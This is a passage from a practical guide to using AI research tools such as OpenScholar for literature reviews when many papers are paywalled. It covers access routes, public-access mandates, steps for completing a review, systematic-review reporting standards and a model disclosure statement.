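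| An AI agent with a library login | Most of what the library subscribes to | An AI plan and library membership | Doubtful: contracts often ban automated downloading | The agent's log, if the user saves it |
| Uploading PDFs | Any paper the user already has | Free, or an AI plan | Depends on the library's contract and the AI service's terms | The list of files |
| Author copies in repositories | Papers whose authors deposited a copy | Free | Anyone may read; reuse depends on the licence | Everything |

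The publishers' tools differ in what they search. Elsevier's ScienceDirect AI uses the full text of articles and book chapters on Elsevier's own platform. Scopus AI and Clarivate's Web of Science Research Assistant cover many publishers but work mainly from abstracts, so they can show that a paper exists without adding its details. A subscription collection can also have a poor search tool. Tay, in *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me*, finds that older databases mostly gain little from using a language model only to write keyword searches.

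Licensed connections let an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT query a publisher's collection during a conversation. Wiley launched one, its AI Gateway, in October 2025. Wiley's platform has 62 of the 102 Spanish plume articles, so a connection covering all 62 would give access to 61% of that literature, but it might add almost nothing on another topic. Users should also check whether the licence covers older volumes.

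Agents with a library login have the best test results of the five, since signing in nearly doubled the number of articles Codex found. Al Kalbani and colleagues used only entry-level paid plans, so the AI needn't cost much. Google Scholar interrupted Codex with a CAPTCHA, though, and stopped Claude Code after 15 results. Contracts are a bigger problem, because a publisher that detects mass downloading may suspend access for the whole university. Users should therefore ask a librarian before they use an agent on subscribed journals. In the EU and UK, the research exceptions may override a ban on mining, but they don't require publishers to allow unlimited automated traffic.

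Uploading works only for papers the user already knows about. It suits the last stage of a review, when a reviewer has a short list of important papers and wants help comparing them. Some tools, such as the open-source PaperQA2, can index a folder of PDFs on the user's own computer, but they still send passages from the papers to an outside company if that company runs the language model.

A tool can misread papers even when it has the PDFs. When Al Kalbani and colleagues supplied all 102 articles, three tools correctly identified the 18 substantial ones but also labelled 40% to 79% of the 84 passing mentions as substantial. Two experts who didn't know which tool had written each synthesis found the syntheses largely accurate but saw little insight in them.

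Author copies are the best place to start because anyone can read them for free. Unpaywall's browser extension shows whether one exists. The copy may be an accepted manuscript, which has been through peer review but not the publisher's final editing, so a reviewer who needs an exact number from a table should check it against the published version if possible.

### What public-access rules will change

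New public-access rules will make recent papers free sooner but will add little older work. For example, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) no longer allows a 12-month delay before free release for manuscripts that journals accept on or after 1 July 2025.

Suppose NIH-funded researchers published five papers a year on some topic from 2001 to 2026, 130 in all, and always followed the rules. The 35 papers from 2001 to 2007 came out before the NIH required deposits, and the new policy doesn't cover them. Of the 95 papers since then, about 90 would have been free by the end of 2026 under the old rule too. The new policy only makes the latest five or so free up to a year earlier. That helps someone who needs this year's trials but hardly changes the coverage of the topic.

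New mandates from other funders will have a larger effect. A 2022 White House memorandum told all US federal agencies to require immediate free access by the end of 2025, and Plan S already required it for many European grants. Funders enforce these rules through grant conditions, which they can't easily impose on a paper from 1995, whose authors may have retired and whose publisher usually holds the rights. Publishers can open their archives voluntarily, as the American Meteorological Society does, and authors can deposit old manuscripts if they still have them.

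OpenScholar's downloadable datastore has none of the manuscripts made free under the NIH change, because it ends nine months before the policy began. The web search can fetch the full text of a newer open paper. A future version of the datastore could also include many of these manuscripts if Unpaywall lists them as free. An NIH deposit doesn't give a paper an open licence, though, so a collection that requires open licences would still leave many of them out.

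### Completing a review

A reviewer can fix most of the problems caused by missing paywalled papers without obtaining all of them. The steps below focus on papers that could change a conclusion.

1. Save OpenScholar's answers, with the exact questions, the date and the version of the datastore.
2. Search at least one subscription database that suits the field, such as Embase in medicine or Scopus in engineering. Add Google Scholar if papers may mention the topic only in their main text.
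3. Follow citations from the most relevant papers, back through their references and forward to later papers that cite them. This can turn up papers with no public abstract.
4. Sort the results by publisher, decade and language. If a leading journal or a whole decade is almost absent, search there directly.
5. Mark the decisive papers. These usually include the largest study, the longest follow-up, the earliest paper and anything whose abstract disagrees with the draft.
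6. Get their full texts. Try a free copy first, then the library, interlibrary loan and an email to the author. Buying a single article often costs $30 to $50, which may be worth it for one that could reverse a finding.
7. Check every claim that no research exists. If the new searches also find nothing, write "we found no studies" and say where you looked.
8. Rewrite each conclusion that the new papers affect, and check it against the papers themselves.

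Al Kalbani and colleagues advise researchers to check each claim in an AI-written synthesis and not to use the text as a first draft. This is good advice for the last step, because a reviewer who only inserts new citations into OpenScholar's text tends to keep the old conclusion even when the evidence no longer supports it.

In the migraine example, suppose the Leeds trial found two fewer migraine days a month and only mild side effects. From that paper and the Lyon abstract, OpenScholar might write: "The drug prevents about two migraine days a month, and its side effects are mild." The reviewer then gets the full Lyon article, in which one patient in five stopped treatment because of nausea, and the Osaka article, which reports no benefit. The reviewer now has to change the sentence to something like: "Two of three trials found about two fewer migraine days a month, and the third found no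 benefit. Side effects were mild in one trial, but in another a fifth of patients stopped treatment because of nausea." A doctor who would have prescribed the drug based on the first version could reasonably hesitate after reading the second.

How many of the steps are needed depends on the purpose. For a quick answer, it may be enough to get one or two decisive papers and check any claim that no studies exist. A narrative review needs all eight steps. For a systematic review, OpenScholar can only supplement a full search, in which reviewers screen every result against written criteria.

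### Current guidance and a model statement

The main guidance on AI in systematic reviews is RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis), which advises reviewers, developers and publishers. Cochrane and three other organisations that set standards for systematic reviews endorsed it in a joint 2025 position statement. They accept AI if it doesn't compromise the review's rigour, and they hold the authors responsible for the result. Authors should report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as which studies to include. Choosing ten passages from 45 million papers is such a judgement, so a reviewer who relies on OpenScholar's selection should say so.

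Cochrane requires reviewers to search well beyond what OpenScholar covers. They must search MEDLINE, Cochrane's register of trials and, if they have access, the subscription database Embase. They must also search trial registries, which can contain results that were never published as papers.

PRISMA 2020, the standard checklist for reporting systematic reviews, requires the full search strategy for each database and the date of each search. Its flow diagram has a box for reports that the reviewers sought but couldn't retrieve. If OpenScholar used only a paper's abstract, the paper doesn't belong in that box until someone has tried to get the full text. Until then, the reviewer should report it as not yet assessed.

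No rule requires this much detail in a narrative review, but a short statement lets readers judge the gaps for themselves. Here is a model, with invented numbers, for a review of whether school gardens lead children to eat more vegetables:

> On 1 December 2026 we asked OpenScholar four questions, three times each, using the datastore that ends in October 2024. Its answers cited 24 relevant papers. On 2 and 3 December we found another 33 by searching Scopus, Web of Science and the education database ERIC, and by following citations from the first 24. We did not search for studies in languages other than English. We read 46 of the 57 papers in full: 24 that were free online, 19 through a university subscription and 3 through interlibrary loan. We read only the abstracts of another 8, and could obtain neither the abstract nor the full text of the remaining 3, which all date from before 1990.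 The appendix lists our search terms and the 11 papers we did not read in full. OpenScholar wrote the first summary, and one of us then checked every statement in the final text against the cited paper. The paywalled papers changed one conclusion. The summary reported that children continued to eat more vegetables after the programmes ended, but the two longest studies, both paywalled, found no difference after a year. We found no studies of children under four, though some may exist among the papers we could not obtain or in sources we did not search.
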